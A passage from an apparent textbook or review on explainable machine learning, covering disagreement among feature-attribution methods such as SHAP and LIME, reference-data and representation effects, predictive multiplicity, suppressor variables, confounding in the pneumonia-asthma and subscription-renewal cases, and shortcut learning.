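| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that are in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One test used a neural network with seven features, trained to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank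 correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but the correlation was 0.001 for two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 67% of the conflicting pairs that included it, and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one. Of the 14 participants who said they had met such conflicts in their own work, seven had personal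 rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Explanation methods still disagree about which features matter most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) ranked the features of a credit-risk model by SHAP and by LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper warns against averaging such rankings because the result is a third ranking that neither method supports.

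*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting. This is a sensible rule, but methods can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, LIME and the usual version of SHAP both query the model on unrealistic inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This may help with future models, but it doesn't show which explanation of an existing model was right.

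### Two ways to leave a feature out

SHAP has two versions, which can disagree because they fill in the unknown features differently. *Interventional* SHAP averages over everyone in the data, while *observational* SHAP averages only over people who share the known values.

An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters. A model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but its output is just $x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both have a mean of 0. For a person with $x_1=x_2=1$, the average predictions are as follows.

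| Known features | Interventional average | Observational average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional version then draws $x_1$ from the whole population, which gives 0. The observational version looks only at people with $x_2=1$, all of whom also have $x_1=1$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can appear gives the scores:

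$$\text{Interventional:}\quad \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

$$\text{Observational:}\quad \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5$$

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional scores are the right ones because the thing being explained is a computer program, and anyone can change one of its inputs while leaving the rest alone, even if those features change together in real people. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose, and they illustrate each case with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's features with average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional scores. They also simulated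 a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The observational scores found more of the 40, because the model had used only a few genes from each group of related ones and the observational scores spread credit across the whole group.

Both versions have problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the observational version needs a further model of how the features are related, while the interventional version feeds the model unfamiliar inputs. In the example above, those inputs describe people whose $x_2$ differs from their $x_1$, and no such people exist.

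### Whether a model "uses" a protected attribute

Suppose that $x_1$ is an applicant's postcode and $x_2$ is ethnicity, in a city so segregated that one determines the other. The interventional score for ethnicity is 0, which is correct in that the model ignores the ethnicity field, but its predictions differ between ethnic groups exactly as they would if it used the field. The observational score of 0.5 reflects the link between ethnicity and postcode, but also suggests that the model uses ethnicity directly. If the lender switched to a model that used ethnicity and ignored postcode, both observational scores would still be 0.5, so they cannot show whether a model discriminates openly or through a proxy.

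*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives a less extreme case. A removal company's hiring model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. In the paper's invented data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, observational SHAP gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, as though the model used both equally. Interventional SHAP gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting.

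An observational score can be nonzero even for a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index still got a nonzero score, because it is related to those features. They suggest that such scores could help detect indirect reliance on a sensitive feature that the developer has excluded, though they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could do this too. A lender that reports a score of zero for ethnicity should say which version of SHAP it used, because a zero from the interventional version doesn't show that the lender treats ethnic groups alike.

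### Compared with whom?

SHAP explains the difference between one prediction and the average prediction for a group, called the reference or background data, so the explanation depends on which group is chosen. Merrick and Taly examined a high-income applicant whom a model had rejected with a predicted default risk of 0.28. They calculated the SHAP scores twice, once against all applicants and once against accepted applicants only.

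| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Someone who saw only the left column would conclude that credit score and income did not affect the rejection. A rejected applicant probably wants the right column, since she is asking why others got a loan and she did not.

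A score near zero can also be an average of large effects that cancel. Merrick and Taly studied a model of hourly bicycle hire in which the hour of the day scored only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. When they compared the case with one reference hour at a time, the hour of the day had the largest effect in over 60% of comparisons, sometimes raising the prediction and sometimes lowering it.

*RelShap* (2026) maintains that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as the data match the distribution the model was trained on. If so, it should matter little whether the reference data are the training set or the full dataset. Accepted applicants are a different population, however, so the claim may not apply when they are the reference data. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues more generally that a reader needs to know the reference data to interpret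 SHAP scores usefully.

### When disagreement is harmless

Much of this disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that when two methods differ, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each defines importance by its own assumptions. For example, if a linear model's prediction rises by 0.01 for each extra £1,000 of income, the gradient for income is 0.01. But for an applicant with exactly average income, the interventional SHAP score is zero, because it is the weight times the distance from the mean. Both are right, since a pay rise would improve her prediction, but her present income doesn't make it differ from the average.

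The results of Krishna and colleagues partly support this reply. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, as one would expect if the first pair measures sensitivity to small changes and the second divides a prediction among the features.

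Explanation methods that disagree may be answering different questions, but pointing this out helps a loan officer only if each explanation states which question it answers. "Top reasons for this decision" does not state it. The difference in questions also doesn't justify a method that gives two answers to the same question.

### The same method, run twice

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and person, drawing a new random sample of 100 reference cases each time. In one credit refusal, the top three reasons were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan length. After a rerun, they were savings, current account status and credit history.

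That was an extreme case, and results varied widely between datasets. With one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. With the same type of network on a smaller credit dataset and a diabetes dataset, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. When several features have similar scores, small changes in those scores can easily reorder them. Confident predictions did not reliably have stable explanations.

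Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a small set of typical cases. The runs then agreed much better, but on the large credit dataset their top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training data. A lender can therefore get consistent explanations that differ from those its full data would give.

Ordinary data preparation can also change explanations. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that SHAP scores depend on choices such as how a dataset encodes race or whether it groups ages into bands. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with bands. In 45–94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP score for age changed substantially but the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's score for age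 was less affected relative to its usual variation between runs, mainly because that variation was so large.

### Equally accurate models

Even a perfectly stable explanation describes only the model that the developer happened to choose. Other models may be equally accurate but give the same person different predictions, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers. Model A approves everyone with a high income, and model B approves everyone with low debt.

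| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 30 | 6 | refuse | refuse |
| Low income, low debt | 10 | 5 | refuse | approve |
| High income, high debt | 10 | 5 | approve | refuse |
| High income, low debt | 50 | 45 | approve | approve |

Each model is right about 79 of the 100 borrowers, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy. But the choice changes the decision for 20 borrowers, which may give some of them grounds for appeal.

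The 30 people with a low income and a high debt are refused by both models, but for different reasons. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, each model's average output is 0.60. Interventional SHAP gives −0.60 to income and 0 to debt under model A, and the reverse under model B. The two models' explanations differ less with observational SHAP, which gives −0.425 to income and −0.175 to debt under model A, and the reverse under model B. All these scores are faithful to the models, but a decision-maker who saw only model A's interventional scores might conclude that only income matters for repayment, and one who saw only model B's might conclude that only debt does.

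Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, looked for such conflicts by comparing models 93,510 times across 24 datasets. Among pairs with the same predictions, 35.4% had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type usually agreed, while tree-based and linear models agreed with each other much less. For instance, a linear model adds up the effects of education and experience separately, whereas a tree-based model can learn that experience counts for more in educated people. Predictions counted as the same if they gave the same yes or no, so two models could both refuse a loan applicant while estimating quite different chances that she would repay. This may account for some of the conflict.

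Retraining the same type of model can also change the explanations of its predictions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that on small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while on large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed them more.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

When many explanations are available, whoever provides them can pick a favourable one. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a rejected loan applicant, Alice. Her lender tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender has said it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the explanation about her sex. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked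 if another available one ranks higher under the provider's real criterion.

They tested whether an auditor could notice this selective choice of explanations. On a standard income dataset, they compared ordinary counterfactuals with ones that never involved a sensitive feature such as sex. The two sets often differed less in quality than random runs of the same software did. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average than the ordinary ones. An auditor therefore could not statistically distinguish selective choice from normal variation. Most of the evidence comes from one dataset and one family of counterfactual software, but the underlying cause, a search that stops at one of many valid answers, is common. Günther and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note more generally that a provider can make a model's explanations look harmless.

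Access to the lender's code is of limited help. In one simulated audit, the first 10 cases showed nothing wrong, but a check of 100 cases found 8 in which a better explanation existed under the stated rule. An auditor can rerun the code to confirm that the stated procedure produces the explanation Alice received, but cannot tell from this whether the lender tried other procedures and discarded their results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's freedom beforehand. Providers would follow industry-wide standards for generating and ranking counterfactuals, and would declare their random seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices, before generating explanations.

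## Whether an important feature matters in the world: confounders and suppressors

Even if an explanation describes the model correctly, and other methods and other equally accurate models agree with it, a reader can learn about illness or repayment from it only if premise 3 also holds, that the features relate to the outcome as the reader supposes. Training favours any feature that makes predictions more accurate, and a feature can do that without causing the outcome, and sometimes without having any relationship with it.

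### Four causal roles

*Causality matters in medical imaging* defines A as a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values changes the likelihood of B, with everything else held constant. Forcing a value is different from observing it. People with a premium credit card may repay their loans more often than others, but a bank would have to hand out the cards to see whether the card itself makes a difference. Researchers draw causes as arrows between variables in a causal diagram, and the arrows determine how to interpret an association.

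| Role | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | A common cause of a feature and the outcome | Losing a job leads to both late phone bills and missed loan payments |
| Mediator | A variable through which a feature affects the outcome | Smoking damages the lungs, and the damage raises the risk of death |
| Collider | A common effect of two variables | Pneumonia and a broken leg can each put someone in hospital |
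| Suppressor | A feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature | Sex, when a disease is equally common in men and women but the blood marker for it normally runs higher in men |

Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Hospitalization is one, because pneumonia and a broken leg can both cause it. The two conditions may be unrelated in the general population, but a hospital patient without a broken leg must be there for some other reason, which makes pneumonia more likely. The conditions are therefore associated among hospital patients. *Big Data, Data Science, and Causal Inference* warns that adjusting for a collider, which means comparing only people with the same value of it, creates an association that is not causal.

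A variable's role depends on its causal relationships with the other variables. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* presents three diagrams of a disease's severity, its treatment and the patient's survival, in which treatment is a confounder, a mediator and a collider in turn. A feature's importance score doesn't show which variables cause which, so the reader has to supply that information.

### A useful feature that carries no information

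The blood-marker example comes from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023). Suppose half the women and half the men have the disease. The marker normally measures 1 in women and 2 in men, and the disease adds 1. A reading of 2 could therefore come from an ill woman or a healthy man. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex diagnoses everyone correctly. Its interventional SHAP scores, which average over everyone in the data, are as follows.

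| Patient | Marker | Model's output (1 = ill) | Score for marker | Score for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Ill woman | 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Healthy man | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ill man | 3 | 1 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The explanation attributes the ill woman's diagnosis entirely to her sex and not at all to her blood marker. A doctor would naturally but wrongly conclude that women are more prone to the disease. Observational SHAP assigns 0.25 to each feature in her case, which is less extreme but supports the same conclusion.

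Sex helps the model because the marker is a collider, meaning that both the disease and the patient's sex affect it. Sex is unrelated to the disease across all patients, but among those with a marker reading of 2, every woman is ill and every man is healthy.

Haufe and colleagues use a more general version with two features. The outcome $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$X_1=Y+H_1,\qquad X_2=H_2$$

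where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $X_1$ carries information about the outcome. $X_2$ is pure noise, but it resembles the noise in $X_1$, so a model can use it to clean up $X_1$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the weights of the best possible model, which is a simple weighted sum:

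$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ only sets the scale. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, $c\,s_1/s_2$ is about 1.01, so the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The weight on $X_2$, which has nothing to do with the outcome, is about as large in magnitude as the weight on $X_1$, which carries all the information. The model is right to use $X_2$, because adding it to $X_1$ raises the best achievable accuracy from about 87% to about 97%, although $X_2$ alone does no better than a coin toss.

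When $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=-1$, the value of $x_2$ suggests that noise has pulled $x_1$ down by about 1, so the model predicts +1. Interventional SHAP gives 0.14 to $X_1$ and 0.71 to $X_2$, while the observational scores are 0.51 and 0.35. Looking only at the top-ranked features would not help, because the weight of $X_2$ can be more than twice that of $X_1$ at other noise levels.

### The statistical association property

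Haufe and colleagues turn this problem into a test for explanation methods. A method has the *statistical association property* if a feature that it scores as important is always associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The requirement is only that the feature and the outcome be related in some way, whether or not one causes the other.

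Most popular methods fail it on the two-feature example:

- Plain gradients and LIME fail because they reproduce the model's weights, one of which is −0.71 for $X_2$.
- SHAP fails in both its interventional and its observational versions. Integrated Gradients fails too, as do the usual forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes scores backwards through a neural network.
- Counterfactual explanations fail because the smallest change that flips the decision involves both features. In the case above, it lowers $X_1$ by 0.60 and raises $X_2$ by 0.61.
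- Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, and partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, both treat $X_2$ as important.

Deletion tests can't detect the mistake, because removing $X_2$ does make the model worse. A simpler model wouldn't solve the problem either, since this one is already a sum of two terms.

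The methods that pass use both the model and the relationships between features in the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For $X_2$, the contribution from its own weight exactly cancels the contribution from its resemblance to $X_1$, so its score is zero. PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to nonlinear models, and Haufe and colleagues report that they have the property under well-defined conditions.

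A good defence of the methods that fail is that they describe the function, not the data. Changing $X_2$ does change this model's output, so a score of zero would mislead a developer deciding which inputs the software needs. Janzing and colleagues take the same view of explanations in their case for interventional SHAP. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that importance can mean influence on the model, but they argue that readers usually take it to mean a relationship with the outcome. A neurologist who sees a highlighted brain region will probably assume it is connected with the disease.

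The defence succeeds for premise 1 but does not support premise 3. It also undermines the common practice of checking a model by asking an expert whether its important features make medical sense. In the blood-marker example, a doctor who knows that the disease is equally common in both sexes might reject a perfect model for "using" sex. An auditor might make the same mistake with a protected attribute. If the hospital removed sex from the model, an ill woman and a healthy man with the same reading would get the same prediction, so one of them would be misdiagnosed. A high score for a hospital's tag on an X-ray could mean that the tag predicts illness, or that the model is correcting for that hospital's scanner.

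A method with the association property can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs only when exactly one of two gene variants is present, and each variant is independently present in half the population. Together the variants determine the disease, but neither alone is associated with it, so the method would have to score both as unimportant. Haufe and colleagues mention discovering such genetic interactions as one of the hopes for explainable AI, but a criterion that considers one feature at a time is not enough for that. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues did not study interacting features, and they expect real suppressors to have a slight association with the outcome. Their example proves that an irrelevant feature can get a high score, but it does not measure how often this happens in hospitals or banks.

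### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma *lowered* the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project's neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had surely learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

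Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, with an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues later analyzed pneumonia records from 1989 in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). After accounting for the other recorded risk factors, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain.

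These explanations were faithful and the pattern in the records was real, but relying on that pattern could still have killed people. The invented figures below illustrate how, for patients who are otherwise alike.

| | Risk if sent home | Risk on an ordinary ward | Risk in intensive care | Share sent to intensive care | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 30% | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |
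| No asthma | 15% | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous in every setting, yet the asthmatic patients have the lower death rate because nearly all of them got the best care. A model trained on the last column would correctly predict a 7.4% risk of death for an asthmatic patient under the hospital's usual practice. If the hospital sent such patients home because of this prediction, 30% of them would die.

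Whether this is confounding depends on which effect is in question, though people often call it that, including Lengerich and colleagues. Intensive care is a mediator of asthma's effect on death, because asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents death. It isn't a confounder of that effect, because a confounder would have to cause asthma, and intensive care for pneumonia doesn't. Asthma has a harmful direct effect and a protective effect through treatment, and in these records the protective one was larger. Asthma does confound the effect of intensive care on death, because it influences both who gets intensive care and who dies.

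Hospital admission may also have been a collider, because the records cover patients in hospital, and both asthma and severe pneumonia are reasons to admit someone. If doctors admitted asthmatic patients with milder pneumonia than other patients, the asthmatic patients would have had a lower death rate even with identical treatment. Caruana (2017) adds another likely mediator in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*: people with asthma watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner.

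The prediction can still be correct under any of these diagrams. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue that the model estimated the risk of death with usual hospital care, whereas its users wanted to know the risk without it. The developers of a 1997 version had stated that they were assuming the two risks would be similar for low-risk patients. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future claims would want the model to count asthma as protective.

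How to repair the model depends on this diagnosis. Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Lasko and colleagues object that this treats only the symptom, and the records include no patients who were sent home, whose outcomes would be needed to learn how large the new term should be. According to Caruana, leaving asthma out of the data doesn't solve the problem either. Wheezing, for instance, is another of the 46 features and could partly stand in for it.

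A better approach is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) says the target should have been the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) proposes predicting how patients would fare without treatment, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know before sending someone home. Both targets are hypothetical, so accuracy on past records cannot confirm the predictions. *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains that such predictions normally require data on everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Randomised trials can check them, because chance decides who gets each treatment.

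Acting on a prediction that is right today can make it less reliable. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes this as a prediction paradox, in which doctors who act on predictions change the treatment practice on which those predictions depended.

The asthma case is a success for readable models, but it depended on the finding being absurd enough for a doctor to see at once that something was odd. The rule-learning program had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns until researchers used the newer model two decades later. A misleading pattern that looked sensible might have gone unnoticed even longer.

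### Which customers renew, and why

The SHAP software's documentation includes an example of this pattern. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business and train a tree-based model on eight features to predict who will renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of each feature. Two variables affect renewals but are hidden from the model: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has encountered.

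SHAP ranks the discount, advertising spending and the number of reported bugs as the three most important features. Someone who relied on SHAP to decide how to increase renewals would make the wrong decision about all three.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less (hidden) |
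| Advertising | More advertising, more renewals | None | The company advertises more to heavy users and after recent upgrades (both measured) |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None; encountering bugs slightly reduces renewals | Customers who need the product report more bugs (hidden) |
| Sales calls | More calls, slightly more renewals | Larger increase than SHAP suggests | Part of the effect passes through other interactions with the customer, a separate feature |
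| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase | No important difference |

The bug result is absurd enough to make a manager suspicious, but a marketing department would expect the advertising result. Dillon and colleagues say the company might discover the error only after spending more on advertising and not getting the renewals it expected.

The model works as intended in every row. The finance department can forecast next year's revenue using the fact that customers who report bugs tend to renew. Training also favours simple models, which can lead the model to use advertising instead of its causes, usage and recent upgrades, because advertising summarises both in one number.

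### What adjustment can repair

The company can correct the advertising error because it has measured both confounders. In a smaller, invented example of how adjustment works, heavy users see more advertising and also renew more often.

| Customers | Many ads: renewed | Few ads: renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Light users | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
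| Everyone | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

Advertising seems to add 24 percentage points, but among customers with the same level of usage it adds nothing.

With many features there are too few identical customers to compare, so Dillon and colleagues use a method called double machine learning. One model predicts each customer's advertising from the possible confounders, and another predicts renewal from the same confounders. The method then checks whether customers who saw more advertising than predicted also renewed more than predicted. In the simplest version, the estimated effect is

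$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i (T_i-\hat T_i)(Y_i-\hat Y_i)}{\sum_i (T_i-\hat T_i)^2}$$

where $T_i$ is the advertising for customer $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 if the customer renewed and 0 otherwise, and the hats mark the two models' predictions. In the simulation, the method correctly finds no evidence that advertising has an effect (p = 0.85). It can do this only because advertising varies somewhat between otherwise similar customers. If usage and upgrades determined it completely, there would be nothing left to compare.

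Adjusting for every available feature is not always right. Sales calls lead to further interactions, which encourage renewal. If an analyst adjusts for interactions, the estimated effect of sales calls leaves out the part that passes through them. Dropping interactions from the model fixes this. Dillon and colleagues say that when the causal diagram is uncertain, adjusting for a feature is generally safer than leaving it out, because failing to adjust tends to produce spurious effects. This is reasonable when the feature could be either a confounder or a mediator, but adjusting for a collider can also produce spurious effects.

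Adjustment fails for the discount because none of the other seven features fully captures how much the customer needs the product. Even after adjusting for all of them, double machine learning estimates a large *negative* effect. More data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. The company could find the true effect by giving discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on need.

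When a full experiment is impossible, other methods can sometimes partly replace it. In an instrumental-variable study, the company randomly encourages some customers to use a product feature, for instance by email, and uses that encouragement to estimate the feature's effect. A difference-in-differences study compares changes over time between groups that received something new at different dates. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a sharp cut-off, such as a minimum revenue for a special offer. All three methods need evidence about why customers were treated differently, which SHAP scores don't provide.

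### Recent combinations of attribution and causal inference

Researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the scores. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) proposed a causal version of SHAP alongside the interventional and observational ones. In its example, a gene influences smoking, smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes chest pain. If a model predicts cancer from smoking alone, interventional SHAP gives all the credit to smoking. The causal version splits the credit between smoking and the gene, and gives chest pain none. The method assumes that the analyst already knows the causal diagram. It also still explains the model's output, so if the model used chest pain to predict cancer, chest pain would get credit even though relieving it would not treat the cancer.

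Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use the SHAP formula for a different purpose: finding out which measured variables distort the estimated effect of a treatment. For any group $S$ of those variables, they define the remaining bias as

$$b_S=\delta_S-\tau_S$$

where $\delta_S$ is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people after adjusting only for $S$, and $\tau_S$ is the effect for the same people after adjusting for everything measured. In the small advertising example, the bias is 24 points with no adjustment and zero after adjusting for usage, so usage gets a score of 24 points. With several variables, the method averages the change in bias over every order of adding them.

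In simulations with known confounders, the method gave those variables the highest scores. In data from an HIV trial that had assigned treatments at random, the scores were near zero, as they should be, and rose for the right variables when the researchers added artificial confounding. They also applied the method to a study of heart catheterisation in intensive care, where the confounders it identified included a severity score. That is medically plausible, but the true confounders in those data are unknown.

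The method assumes that each recorded outcome is the one the recorded treatment would produce, that every kind of patient had some chance of either treatment, and that there are no unmeasured confounders. The last assumption matters most here. For the discount, the method could rank the seven other features by how much adjusting for each changes the estimate, but could not detect that the estimate is still wrong after adjusting for all of them. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because a variable's contributions to the bias can cancel each other out.

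Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, estimated how sellers' failure to respond to customers affects sales at a large company. Unresponsiveness seemed to increase sales when they adjusted for one other feature, but reduced sales when they adjusted for three. They call the second result's sign correct, and it probably is, but they knew which answer to expect. An analyst who adds confounders until the result looks right is using intuition to choose the evidence, and would have no such guide for a question whose answer nobody knew.

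Lengerich and colleagues use the distortion instead of trying to remove it. They assume that a patient's untreated risk usually rises smoothly as a measurement gets worse, so a sudden drop suggests that doctors begin a treatment at that point. In intensive-care records, the risk of death falls once blood sodium passes 150 units, although higher sodium is more dangerous. Treatment records show that doctors give more water and electrolytes at about that level. This doesn't prove that patients just below the threshold would benefit from the same treatment, but doctors can test whether they would.

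### When a causal reading is justified

A reader can treat a feature's score as evidence of a cause if they have good reason to think the feature varied independently of everything else that affects the outcome. In the subscription example, the regional economy meets this condition, and SHAP estimates its effect roughly correctly. An analyst can use the software to show that the economy is unrelated to the other *measured* features, but needs knowledge of the business to rule out hidden confounders.

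Random assignment is the best reason for this belief, but a SHAP score can still misstate the feature's effect. The simulation assigns sales calls at random, yet SHAP understates their effect because the model also includes the interactions that the calls lead to. To measure the effect, the analyst has to leave the feature's consequences out of the model or, better, compare the outcomes of the randomised groups directly.

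Without random assignment, a causal claim needs a causal diagram that experts in the field can defend, measurements of all the important confounders, and an adjustment that leaves out mediators and colliders. It also needs enough comparable people who differ in the feature. An analyst who has all this can estimate the effect directly, so the attribution is mainly useful for suggesting which features to examine.

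Advising rejected applicants on what to change is especially hard. Haufe and colleagues cite earlier research showing that recommending the right change generally requires knowing the complete causal diagram, which ordinary records cannot supply. A lender can randomly vary the length of its loans to learn how length affects repayment, but it cannot randomly assign incomes to test the advice to earn more.

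## Shortcuts in training data and whether explanations expose them

Patients with asthma really did survive pneumonia more often in the hospitals that supplied the records. Other patterns exist only because of how someone put a dataset together, and these threaten premise 4, that the training and test data are sound. A *shortcut* is a signal that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it, such as a hospital's name printed in the corner of an X-ray. Shortcuts often arise through a confounder. In this example, the confounder is the hospital, which determines both the printed name and how ill the patients tend to be. Many people hope that explanations will reveal shortcuts before they do harm. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, for instance, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) expect explanations to help doctors detect when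 a model relies on artifacts or institutional biases.

### How a shortcut gets into the data

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chest X-rays from a lung clinic, where 900 patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a general hospital, where 100 do. Each site prints its name on its images. A rule that predicts pneumonia whenever the clinic's name appears is correct for 1,800 of the 2,000 patients. If a rule based on the lungs is correct for only 1,700, training will favour the rule based on the name. Testing the model on held-out images from the same two sites won't reveal the problem, because the name predicts pneumonia just as well there. The rule is useless at a third hospital, where the clinic's name doesn't appear on the images.

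Neural networks also tend to rely on features that are easy to learn. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that networks often use watermarks or background textures instead of more complex features that matter for the task.

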